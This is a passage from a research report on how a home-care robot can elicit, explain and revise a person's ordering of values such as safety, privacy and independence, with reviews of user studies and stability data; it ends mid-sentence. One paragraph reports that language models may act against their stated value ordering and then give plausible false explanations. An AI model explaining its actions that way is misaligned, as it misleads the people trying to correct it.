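If the robot still goes in after the first swap, it isn't using her ordering. If it changes its action after the second swap, something other than her priorities is affecting it, perhaps the wording of the prompt. The tester also needs a case in which the second swap should change the robot's action, such as a choice between walking beside her with the camera on and holding her arm with the camera off, if both are equally safe. Shuffling the order of the options, as Han and colleagues did, helps to rule out the possibility that the robot favours whichever option comes first.

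Finally, the tester picks some of the robot's actions and traces each one back to something the woman said. For a call to her husband, the record should show that the robot saw she couldn't stand, the options it compared, their scores, the rule and the ordering. Next to each priority and tolerance that affected the result, the record should show her answer and when she gave it. If the tolerance of 0.15 has no answer beside it, a programmer chose it, and someone should ask her about it. This kind of trace requires a system that represents values explicitly, which Morgan and Wyner distinguish from a system that merely behaves in line with those values.

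### Telling three faults apart

When the robot does something the woman objects to, the tester should first check whether the robot saw the situation correctly. If it did, one of three things has gone wrong.

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | She put safety first but was picturing the stairs | The action follows from the value model, and the model matches what she said | Her answer |
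| Wrong model of the answer | She accepted a little more risk for the sake of privacy, but the programmer entered no tolerance | The action follows from the model, but the model doesn't match what she said | The scores, the decision rule or the way the programmer recorded her answer |
| Disobedience to the model | By the model the robot should call her husband, but it goes in | The action doesn't follow from the model | The planner |

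To find out which it is, the tester first recalculates the decision by hand from the stored scores, rule and ordering to see whether the robot disobeyed its model. If it didn't, the tester compares the model with the interview notes to see whether someone recorded her answer wrongly. It makes sense to ask her whether she would now answer differently only if neither check finds an error.

Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose she gave the wrong answer, but the robot ignores it and follows its default, which happens to be what she wanted. She has no reason to complain, and new cases may not reveal the problem. The swap test can reveal it, because the robot's behaviour won't change when her ordering does.

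Changing her ordering is the right fix only for a wrong answer. If she changes it because the robot disobeyed its model, the recorded ordering will no longer match her priorities, and the robot may keep behaving the same way.

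## Explaining decisions so that the person can correct the ordering

A tester with the robot's records can recalculate a decision and find out where it went wrong, but the woman usually can't. She knows that she was holding on to the wall, that the robot phoned her husband, and that he arrived some minutes later. If she wants the robot to act differently next time, she has to work out what to change, relying mostly on the robot's explanation.

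Van der Waa and colleagues designed supervised autonomy on the assumption that explanations improve the next elicitation. For that to happen, several things have to go right in order:

1. She notices the decision and can say what she would have preferred.
2. The explanation tells her which value decided between the two actions, and which facts and scores the robot relied on.
3. She judges where the fault lies. The robot may have misread the situation, the designer may have scored an option badly, or she may have put her values in the wrong order.
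4. She changes the part that was wrong and leaves the rest alone.
5. In the next similar situation the robot does what she wanted, and it doesn't start making new mistakes elsewhere.

She can also only change what she has access to. If a screen shows her three value cards and nothing else, she will probably move the cards, even when the error came from the camera.

### How an explanation can lead to the wrong change

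In the earlier scored example, the robot put safety first, then privacy and then independence, with a tolerance of 0.15 on safety. It called her husband because doing so was nearly as safe as coming in (0.8 against 0.9) and more private (0.5 against 0.2). Suppose she wanted it to come in, because by then she was frightened and no longer cared about the camera.

The robot might explain, "I called your husband because your safety comes first." This is true, since safety ruled out waiting outside. But safety doesn't explain why the robot stayed out of the bathroom, since going in would have been even safer. She concludes that the robot cares too much about safety, so she ranks privacy above it. Next time the robot waits outside, and she gets less help than before.

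A better explanation would be, "I called him instead of coming in because that was nearly as safe and more private." This shows her that privacy decided it, so she moves privacy to the bottom. The robot still calls, because calling also beats coming in on independence, by 0.5 to 0.3. Of the six possible orderings, the two that start with safety make the robot call, and the other four make it wait. It comes in only if the tolerance drops below 0.1, meaning she accepts less extra risk for the sake of her other values. An explanation can therefore identify the right value and still lead her to make a change that has no effect.

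Explanations can also be false, since a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action. Han and colleagues found that models told to put one value first often chose an action that served a different one. If such a model then cites the woman's ordering as its reason, she may revise an ordering that never affected the decision. To avoid this, the explanation should come from the same calculation that chose the action.

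### Four kinds of explanation

The robot can explain a decision by stating how sure it was (a confidence explanation), by listing which aspects of the situation counted for or against the decision (a feature attribution), or by comparing the decision with a named alternative (a contrastive explanation). It can also tell the person what change to her ordering would have changed the action.

| Kind | What the robot tells her | What it helps her find | What it leaves out |
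|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I was 60 per cent sure that you couldn't stand by yourself." | A misread situation | Which value decided |
| Feature attribution | "For calling him: it's fairly safe, and it keeps me out of the bathroom. Against: you then depend on him." | A consideration that is missing or misjudged | Which consideration tipped the balance |
| Contrastive | "I called him instead of coming in because that was nearly as safe and more private." | The value that decided between these two options | Every option she didn't ask about |
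| Change of ordering | "If privacy came before safety, I would have waited outside. No order of your three values would have made me come in. For that, you would have to accept less extra risk." | Whether moving a value would help, and which one | Whether the scores and facts were right |

A confidence figure is most useful when it concerns a single fact. If the robot tells a person it was only 60 per cent sure that she couldn't stand, and she was standing well, she knows that her ordering can stay as it is. A figure for the whole decision, such as "70 per cent sure that calling was right", combines doubt about her balance with how close the options were, so she can't tell which of the two to address. Someone should also check that when the robot is 60 per cent sure of something, it is true about 60 per cent of the time.

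A feature attribution is useful for spotting what the robot overlooked. If her husband needs ten minutes to get home and the list doesn't mention the delay, the safety score for calling him is probably too high. But people may assume that the first or largest item on the list determined the decision. Here safety would top the list, even though it favored coming in over calling him.

To give a contrastive explanation, the robot has to know which alternative the person has in mind. Letting her name it is safer than assuming she means the robot's second choice. If she wanted the robot to come in, explaining why it didn't wait outside doesn't help her.

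Software can produce the fourth kind by running the decision again with a different ordering. It starts by swapping neighbouring values, the smallest changes, and reports the first swap that alters the action. Five values have only four neighbouring pairs and 120 orderings, so a program with an explicit decision rule can try every one. If no ordering gives the action she wanted, the software can vary the tolerance, the scores and the facts in the same way. Here it would find that the robot would have come in if coming in had scored above 0.5 on privacy, and that it would have stayed outside if it had treated her as able to stand.

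This method is less reliable when a language model chooses the action directly from a written instruction. The model may react to the new wording rather than the new priorities, so the person can't be sure that the reported swap changed the action. Any explanation that names a change may also sound to her like a recommendation. A later section discusses explanations that persuade.

### Turning "why not?" into an explanation

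Someone who asks why the robot called her husband is usually asking why it didn't do something else. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers such questions about a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Each action and each fact about the world has a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. The system turns each of three ethical principles into a change to the planning problem, so that any plan the planner then finds satisfies that principle.

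| Principle | When a plan is permissible | What the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It contains no inherently bad action | Removes the bad actions from those available |
| Utilitarianism | It ends in one of the best situations that the planner can reach | Makes the best imaginable outcome the goal, then the next best, until the planner finds a plan. If that outcome doesn't include the original goal, no plan is permissible |
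| Do no harm | No bad fact that holds at the end was caused by the plan | Marks every bad fact that an action brings about, and requires an ending without marked facts |

Krarup and colleagues explain the rest with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would send it down another track, where it would kill one. Suppose a planning system that follows the do-no-harm principle recommends leaving the lever alone. The exchange then runs as follows:

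1. The user asks, "Why did you refrain from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it?" and names the principle that the answer should refer to.
2. The system adds a requirement that the plan must include pulling the lever, and keeps the principle in force.
3. The planner looks for a plan that meets both conditions. In this case there is none, so the system drops the principle and finds a plan that pulls the lever anyway.
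4. The system works out why the principle allows or forbids each of the two plans.
5. It puts the difference into words. Leaving the lever alone is permissible because the man's action doesn't cause the five deaths, and pulling it is impermissible because his action would cause the one death.
6. The user can ask again, perhaps under another principle. Under utilitarianism, the system answers that pulling the lever is permissible, because five saved lives are better than one.

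The fourth step matters for anyone who wants to correct the plan. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one makes it impermissible under deontology. A user who hears about only one will remove it and get another impermissible plan. The system can avoid this by reporting both.

The same technique could answer the woman's question. The software would generate a plan in which the robot comes in, compare it with the plan the robot carried out, and report how they differ on safety, privacy and independence. But the system was built for principles that either permit or forbid a plan. A programmer would have to replace those tests with the woman's ordering and its tolerance, which Krarup and colleagues didn't try.

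They did test whether the explanations help people understand the robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after removing anyone who took less than three minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the trolley problem and the robot's judgment of it, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half the explanations covered only pulling the lever, and the other half also covered leaving it alone. This made six groups of 37 to 44 people.

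The participants then read about a different case, in which a man on a bridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgments about this case, regardless of their own views. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read either of the other explanations. All these differences were statistically significant for both lengths of explanation.

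The participants must have used the reasons, not just the verdicts. The short deontological and utilitarian explanations gave the same verdict, that the man may pull the lever, but the two groups who read them made different predictions about the bridge. However, no group received a verdict without a reason, so the study can't show how much the reasons improved on the verdict alone.

The longer, contrastive explanations had no significant advantage. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out for themselves why the other option was rejected. That is easy with two options, since a reason for one is often a reason against the other. At the bathroom door there are three, and the person can't tell from a reason for calling the husband whether the robot decided against coming in to protect privacy or independence. Contrastive explanations may therefore help more in the home-care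 case than in the study. The study also didn't test the back-and-forth that the system was designed for, because the participants hadn't asked a question.

Understanding is only the second step of the mechanism. Nobody in this study changed the robot's principle or gave it new instructions, and someone who can predict the robot's behavior may still not know how to correct it.

### Feedback to robots that explain themselves

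*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) did measure what people told the robots afterwards. The participants, all students, played a browser game in which three simulated scouts looked for a safe route across a map. The scouts had four goals: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The screen showed each player a set of weights for these goals throughout the game. The scouts couldn't see these weights and started with equal weights for all four goals.

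In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. The scouts then updated their estimate of the weights based on two assumptions. The first was that players tend to accept routes that serve the important goals. The second was that players try to teach, and so choose the combination of answers that would bring the scouts' estimate closest to the right weights.

The three groups differed only in what the scouts explained. One group saw only the proposed routes. A second also got a sentence about each route's main advantage, such as being among the best for saving time. The third got this sentence and a fuller explanation that included each route's drawbacks ("at the cost of map exploration and resource collection") and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

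| | No explanation | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Match between the scouts' final ranking of the goals and the true one (−1 to 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average playing time, in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |

If there are no ties, a match of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60 per cent of the pairs of goals correctly, and a match of 0.5 means 75 per cent. Since the scouts used the same learning method in every group, the improvement came from players giving more useful feedback when they received explanations. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

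Yuan and colleagues also asked the players to estimate the weights that the scouts were currently using. Players who saw only the routes were no better at this after 15 rounds than at the start. Players who received full explanations made better estimates than those who received brief ones, but this didn't lead to better feedback.

Detail may not have helped the players because, as Yuan and colleagues mention, they were already too busy with the map to attend to it. Another possible reason is that they could do little with what they knew. They accepted or rejected three routes per round, which allows only eight possible answers, and a rough idea of the scouts' goals may be enough to pick a good one. The woman can do more, since she can move a value, question a score or tell the robot that it misjudged her balance. Detail might help her even though it didn't help the players, but that is a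 guess.

### How much explanation is worth reading

A round took a little over 80 seconds with or without the brief explanation. With the full explanation, it took about two minutes, nearly 40 seconds longer, and the scouts gained no clear benefit. These times include everything the players did in a round, so the difference isn't purely reading time.

Forty seconds doesn't matter much to someone reviewing one bad morning that evening, but it would matter to a carer who looks after ten robots or to anyone who has to act on the explanation immediately. A later section describes how health professionals used explanations under time pressure.

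A sensible compromise is for the home-care robot to start with one contrastive sentence and offer the rest on request. If the woman replies that she was standing well, the robot has found a fault in its perception and doesn't need to discuss her values. If she accepts the facts but still dislikes the decision, the robot can tell her which change to her ordering would have made a difference. She then reads the full explanation only when she is about to change something, which is when a mistake would have serious consequences.

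Designers shouldn't choose between explanations on user ratings alone, because ratings don't measure whether an explanation helps users find a fault. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs. Users gave the highest ratings for trust and satisfaction to the one that balanced detail with clarity, although most differences on individual questions weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. In the scout game, the quality of users' feedback differed significantly between the groups, but their trust did not.

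### Robots that name what they are unsure of

The scouts explained proposals they had already worked out. A robot can also explain what it doesn't know before it asks for more input. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that learn from demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot's arm through a task.

Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. If they always keep the mug upright but pass a laptop at very different distances, they were probably paying attention to the mug and not to the laptop. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the distance doesn't matter to them or they were too busy to think about it. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varies, compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the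 feature did or didn't matter, and picks out the features that the person seems to have neglected. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, each under three conditions in varying order. In one, the robot simply asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it had learned so far, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the neglected feature. For each condition, participants gave three demonstrations in a task where the neglected feature was distance to a person and three in a task where it was distance to the laptop.

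The researchers scored the movements the robot would choose after learning from the new demonstrations, on a scale where the best available movement scores 1 point higher than the worst. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. The differences were statistically significant but small.

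Much of the benefit came from how the software interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, but not in the other two conditions, it assumed that people had attended to the named feature, so it gave that feature more weight. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the score after an explanation fell by 0.017, much as in the other conditions.

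People who heard the robot's explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it had named, whereas people who had only watched the robot often picked the wrong one. But the demonstrations weren't enough to improve the robot unless the software was also told what they were about. The same probably applies to the woman's corrections. If she moves safety up after the robot explains what it did on a particular morning, the record should show which decision she was correcting and what she had just heard. Otherwise the software may apply her change to situations she wasn't thinking of.

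Naming one feature also made people less consistent on the others. The explanation was always right in this study, so we don't know what happens when a robot names the wrong feature. People might well follow its explanation and neglect the feature that needed their attention.

### When attention to one value hides the trade-off

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the demonstrations with choices between two simulated movements of the arm. This is closer to value elicitation, because people can answer without guiding a robot by hand. Twelve participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot told participants which feature to focus on, and whether it started with everything it had learned from earlier demonstrations or first discarded what it had learned about the neglected features.

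Explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and so did discarding the doubtful conclusions. Combining the two improved learning more than their separate effects would suggest. With an explanation, participants also found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and they reported less workload. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. As in the first study, the method treats an answer that follows an explanation as if it concerned only the named feature, so the improvement may again depend partly on how the software interprets the answers.

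The simulations that Merker and colleagues ran beforehand show a problem that matters a great deal for orderings. When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, robots that used explanations learned quickly from the first few questions and then got worse. They learned a lot about the neglected feature from the answers but nothing about how to balance it against the others. One human participant had the same difficulty, and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". Another preferred to do the balancing personally.

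An ordering consists entirely of comparisons between values. If the robot tells a woman that it isn't sure about her privacy and asks her to focus on that, she will probably say that privacy matters to her, which the robot already knew. It should name both values: "I'm not sure whether your privacy or your safety comes first when you can't stand."

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

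The person also needs to know when to stop correcting. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that a robot's questions affect what people think it knows. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It may learn most by asking the person to compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. Somebody who sees both will think the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

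Their method therefore gives each possible question a score with two parts:

score = I + λB

I is the information the robot expects to gain from the answer. B is how strongly a person who has seen the last few questions should believe in what the robot has learned, and λ sets how much B counts. Early on, I matters most because the robot still has much to learn. As the answers become less informative, B comes to matter most, and the questions look more and more like what the robot would do by itself.

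In an online survey, 50 people viewed questions chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, and correctly inferred which preferences it was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then ran two experiments with a real robot arm, each with ten people. Both experiments compared the combined method with a robot that chose questions only to gain information.

In the first, the robot asked eight questions in each of three tasks and then performed the behaviour it had learned. On a seven-point scale, people rated the combined questions as more revealing of what the robot had learned (5.2 against 3.1) and easier to answer (5.4 against 4.1). Their ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly (5.9 against 5.5).

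The second experiment tested whether this was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants who saw the combined questions recognised that the robot had learned everything except this, while those who saw the purely informative questions were unsure about everything. In another task, participants could answer up to 12 questions and stop when they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four. Those who saw the combined questions stopped after about six, while those who saw the purely informative questions answered all 12 and never decided to deploy the robot.

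For the home-care robot, this suggests that some questions in each round should show the woman what the robot would now do. If it asks her to choose between two mornings that differ only in whether it speaks first, and in both it comes in as soon as she can't stand, she can infer that it has already decided when to come in. If that decision is wrong, she can object before the robot acts on it.

### How far these results carry over

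The best-supported conclusion is that people don't learn enough about a robot by watching it. Players who saw only the scouts' routes never learned what the scouts were aiming for, people who watched the arm often misidentified its mistake, and purely informative questions left people unsure of what the robot knew. These studies used different robots and tasks. Values are presumably harder to see in behaviour than the distance between a mug and a laptop, so a person correcting a moral ordering will probably need some explanation too.

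It is much less certain that an explanation leads to the right correction. In the scout game and in both studies by Merker and colleagues, the researchers gave participants goals to convey to a robot, and explanations helped them do it. Nobody in these studies had to question their own priorities, whereas the woman may have to discover that the ordering she gave was wrong. Habibian and colleagues let people use their own preferences in the first experiment with the arm, but those preferences concerned dishes, targets and shelves.

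None of the studies tested the third step of the mechanism either. The fault was always in what the robot had learned about the person's goals, so no participant had to decide whether the camera, the scores or the ordering was at fault, which is where the home-care example went wrong. Most participants were young, and the samples were small except in the scout game and the study by Krarup and colleagues.

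### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers can check whether a robot has learned goals that they assigned, but they have no correct answer to check against when the question is whether a particular person should put privacy before safety. They can get around this by deliberately introducing an error into the robot's moral ordering.

Participants would first give their own ordering for a set of household scenes, then say what a simulated robot should do in 20 further scenes before seeing what it does. When the robot acts on their ordering, two values would be swapped for some participants, an option would have the wrong score for others, and the robot would misread the scene for a third group. For the rest, nothing would be wrong. Participants would know that a fault was possible, but not whether there was one or which it was, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the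 time.

Each participant would watch the robot make a decision affected by the fault, or an ordinary decision if there was none, and then belong to one of four groups:

| Group | What they get after the decision |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Extra time | The scene and their own earlier answers, to read again for as long as the explanations take |
| Contrastive explanation | Why the robot did this and not the alternative they name |
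| Change of ordering | The same, and which change to the ordering, if any, would have led to the alternative |

They could then change the ordering, a score or the robot's reading of the scene, or leave everything alone. The software would have to treat corrections the same way in every group. Otherwise, the researchers might measure the effect of the weighting instead of the explanation, as nearly happened with the coffee mug.

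The main result would be how many people in each group changed only the altered part. The researchers would also compare the robot's decisions in the 20 further scenes, before and after the correction, with what the participants had asked for, to see whether the correction had fixed one scene at the expense of others. Changes made by people who had no fault to correct would show how often an explanation prompts a needless change. The researchers would ask everyone for their ordering again a week later to help show whether they still held their final priorities.

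If 40 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another found the fault, the researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would need about 400 participants in total, including older people who might live with such a robot. If people given only extra time did as well as those given an explanation, the benefit would have come from thinking again about the scene, and the robot could simply show the woman her own answers.

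## Deciding when to ask again and how to revise the ordering

In spring the woman said that safety comes before privacy when she can't stand by herself. In autumn an interviewer asked again, and she put privacy first. The robot can't follow both answers at once, and which one it should follow depends on why they differ.

### Four reasons for a different answer

The change in her answer may be noise, meaning that she misheard the question or found the two values so close that she could have said either. She may have pictured a different situation, such as sitting in the bath instead of standing by the door. She may have learned more about what the robot does, for example that the care provider can see the pictures from its camera. Or she may care more about privacy than she did in spring.

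| Reason | Follow-up question | What points to this reason | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same question on another day, with the two values in the opposite order | She returns to her old answer or keeps switching | Keep the ordering; if she keeps switching, ask whether the values are equal for her, and record a tie or an open pair |
| Different context | "What were you picturing this time, and what last time?" | She describes two situations | Keep both answers, each with its situation |
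| Better understanding of the robot | "Have you found out anything about the robot since then that matters here?" | She names a fact she didn't know in spring | Correct the scores of the options, then ask about the pair again |
| Changed value | "Was your answer in spring a mistake, or was it right for you then?" | It was right then and isn't now | Replace the old answer, keep it on file with its date, and ask about related pairs |

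The interviewer can ask about context, the robot and the past in one sitting, then repeat the original question on another day. People don't always know why they answered as they did, so the person's replies are evidence but not proof. If the person's values did change, someone should also ask whether the robot caused the change, which a later section discusses.

Treating new knowledge as a changed value leads the designer to revise the wrong thing. If she put privacy first only because of the camera, the designer should lower the privacy score for coming in and leave her ordering unchanged. Once she has a robot without a camera, her spring ordering may give her what she wants. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), 6 of 20 people were unsure of their judgments about who should get a kidney, and some thought more information about the patients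 might change their decision, which could happen without any change in their values.

An invented conversation in *AI Alignment Dialogues* shows how a short question can prevent a wrong revision. John tells a support agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he replies that he only wants more variety and would like to add swimming. Giving exercise a lower priority would therefore have been a mistake.

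Software can do some of this sorting. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether a comment signals a changed preference. The prompt tells the model to look for phrases such as "but now" and to answer no if the person only adds a detail or a condition. This may work for people who say they have changed their minds, but the woman may just give the new answer. To identify differences of context, the interviewer can ask each question once in general and once for a particular setting, as *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values* does.

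### How often people contradict themselves

A robot can't recognise a change in someone's values without knowing how much people's answers vary when their values stay the same. The kidney-allocation study mentioned earlier, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), measured this variation in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The fictional patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them.

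The same six comparisons appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second of two studies. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients or their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. They intended three comparisons to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

People gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on the easy comparisons. On the controversial ones, answers changed 10 to 18 per cent of the time according to the abstract, which is the figure given earlier. The range in the detailed results is slightly lower, at 10 to 14 per cent for the four comparisons on which fewer than 75 per cent of answers agreed. Individuals varied widely, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study always gave their usual answers.

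Boerstler and colleagues counted a change whenever a person chose the patient she usually didn't choose, rather than whenever two consecutive answers differed. Someone who chose patient A in 8 of 10 sessions was therefore 80 per cent stable. If a person departs from her usual answer at random 14 per cent of the time, any two of her answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

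The measure also does not account for the order of the answers. Someone who changed her mind once, choosing A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, scores 50 per cent, the same as someone who alternated between them. So the figures show how much answers vary, but not how much of the variation is noise.

On the controversial comparisons in the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9 to 10 seconds), so haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. Difficulty was more closely linked to it. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the answers (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). A person will probably contradict herself most on values she finds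 nearly equal, so a reversal there is weak evidence that her values have changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, about 6 percentage points more than models of two different people. But even models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 88 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement came from the small number of answers per session.

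*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often on comparisons with more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to know people's reasons.

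In both studies, laypeople made hypothetical decisions about strangers within about two weeks. The results are therefore better evidence about noise than about how someone's values change over a year of living with a robot.

### Updating a belief or overwriting an answer

The robot can allow for noisy answers by estimating, for each pair of values, the probability that the person ranks one above the other, and updating it after every answer. Suppose two answers to the same question differ 15 per cent of the time, only because each is independently wrong with probability e. They differ when exactly one is wrong, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.15 and e is about 0.08.

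Suppose also that the robot is 80 per cent sure that safety outranks privacy for the woman. If it does, she would say "privacy" by mistake 8 per cent of the time. If privacy outranks safety, she would say "privacy" 92 per cent of the time. After she says it once, Bayes' rule gives the new belief that safety comes first:

(0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.92) ≈ 0.26

If she says "privacy" again, the belief falls to about 0.03. The result depends heavily on the error rate, which a designer has to estimate for the person and the pair of values:

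| Chance that one answer is wrong | How often two answers differ | Belief after one contrary answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an easy pair) | 2% | 0.04 | Under 0.001 |
| 8% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 14% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 30% (a very close pair) | 42% | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Anyone who takes a figure from Boerstler and colleagues should use it as the chance that one answer is wrong, not as how often two answers differ. If the robot used 14 per cent as the rate at which two answers differ, it would infer too readily that her priorities had changed.

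The alternative to Bayesian updating is to overwrite the old answer with the new one. At an error rate of 8 per cent, both methods make the robot put privacy first after one contrary answer, because the Bayesian probability that the old order is right is then only 0.26. But that probability is still high enough to be a good reason to ask again, and a robot that overwrites the old answer keeps no record of the doubt.

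The methods lead to different actions when the earlier evidence is stronger. If the robot started with no opinion and she put safety first in two interviews, its belief that she ranks safety first is 0.99. One contrary answer lowers this only to 0.92, so the robot carries on as before, whereas overwriting would make it switch.

That protects her if she misspoke, but it works against her if she meant what she said. She would have to say "privacy" three times before the robot followed her, because the calculation assumes that her real priority never changes. A designer can relax this assumption by allowing for a chance that her priority has reversed since the last interview. If that chance is 10 per cent, the belief drops from 0.99 to 0.89 before she answers, and one contrary answer lowers it to 0.43.

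Overwriting is easier to explain, needs no estimated error rate and responds immediately to a real change. But if her priority is stable, overwriting leaves the robot with the wrong priority 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent if the robot uses the majority of three answers.

The calculation also leaves out her authority over her own bathroom. If she tells the robot to stay out, it shouldn't come in just because its records suggest she probably made a mistake. She may be entitled to have the robot obey her latest instruction at once, even if she takes it back the next day.

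A designer can keep a person's commands separate from the stored ordering of her values. The robot does what she says now, and uses its belief about the ordering only to decide whether someone should ask her about it later and what to do when she can't answer. She should also be able to change the stored ordering immediately if she confirms that she wants to. However, a confirmation a minute later is only weak evidence that the change isn't noise, because she may still be tired or still misunderstand the question.

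### Choosing when to ask

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Gradual changes that nobody mentions | Changes since the last interview | Questions when nothing has changed |
| End of a task | Reactions while she still remembers what happened | Values that the task didn't involve | She may judge the outcome and not the priority |
| Complaint or override | Decisions that she noticed and disliked | Decisions that she didn't notice or put up with | The robot has already done something she didn't want |
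| Case that the ordering doesn't settle | Gaps and open pairs | Changes in pairs that look settled | The answer may come too late for that case |
| New setting | Changes that follow an illness, a move or a new carer | Changes without any visible event | Someone has to tell the robot |

When a person's priorities change, a robot that relies on interviews at fixed intervals acts on the outdated priority for half an interval on average. That is about two weeks with monthly interviews and six months with yearly ones. But more frequent interviews also produce more false alarms. If each monthly interview covers three pairs of values, and two answers to the same question differ 15 per cent of the time even when the person's priorities stay the same, at least one answer will differ from the previous month's in 39 per cent of interviews. That makes four or five false alarms a year, each of which calls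 for follow-up questions.

In an experiment reported in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that asks users for input as it works, reactions to questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. So it makes sense to let the woman choose how often the robot asks about her values.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for asking again after a life event. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences, including food, daily rhythms and attitudes to risk. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

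Some of these changes may be noise, since the estimate doesn't subtract those that would have happened without the event. All but one of the participants were under 40, and the preferences weren't moral orderings. Still, preferences often changed together, so after an event the interviewer should also ask about related pairs.

The robot should ask about the new preference rather than try to infer it. Li and colleagues also gave 25 language models six months of invented conversations in which users mentioned life events without saying how their preferences had changed. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. The researchers then tested two newer models on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra was right 27 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent.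 Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points. So if the woman mentions a new walking frame, the robot should ask whether it changes her preferences.

A sensible but untested plan for the home-care robot would be to respond to every complaint or override, ask questions after it encounters a new setting or an unsettled case, and hold a short interview twice a year in case these miss something. It can save questions that aren't urgent for a quiet afternoon. Asking after every task would probably tire the person it cares for and add little.

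### Systems that revise themselves during use

CLIPR, a system by Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, asks for more information when its decisions get worse. A language model first asks the user a few questions about ordinary preferences, such as whether they like cold drinks, and writes the answers down as numbered rules. The system then decides by these rules and revises them as follows:

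1. The user accepts each decision or names the one they would have preferred.
2. At regular intervals, the system compares its latest accuracy with its past average. It investigates if the latest figure is more than 1.5 standard deviations lower. With an average of 85 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 points, for example, it would investigate below 76 per cent. It always investigates at the start, when it has too little history to compare.
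3. The language model judges whether the rules might be at fault. If so, it asks the user a question and decides whether the answer calls for a new rule.
4. The system adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions that the user has already judged.

In simulations on three sets of household tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83, 48 and 67 per cent of the time, the highest average on each set. It made up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, which learns continually from corrections. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, the check in step 4 rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

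Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then compared CLIPR with CIPHER and with GATE, which also asks questions but works from the raw conversation instead of written rules:

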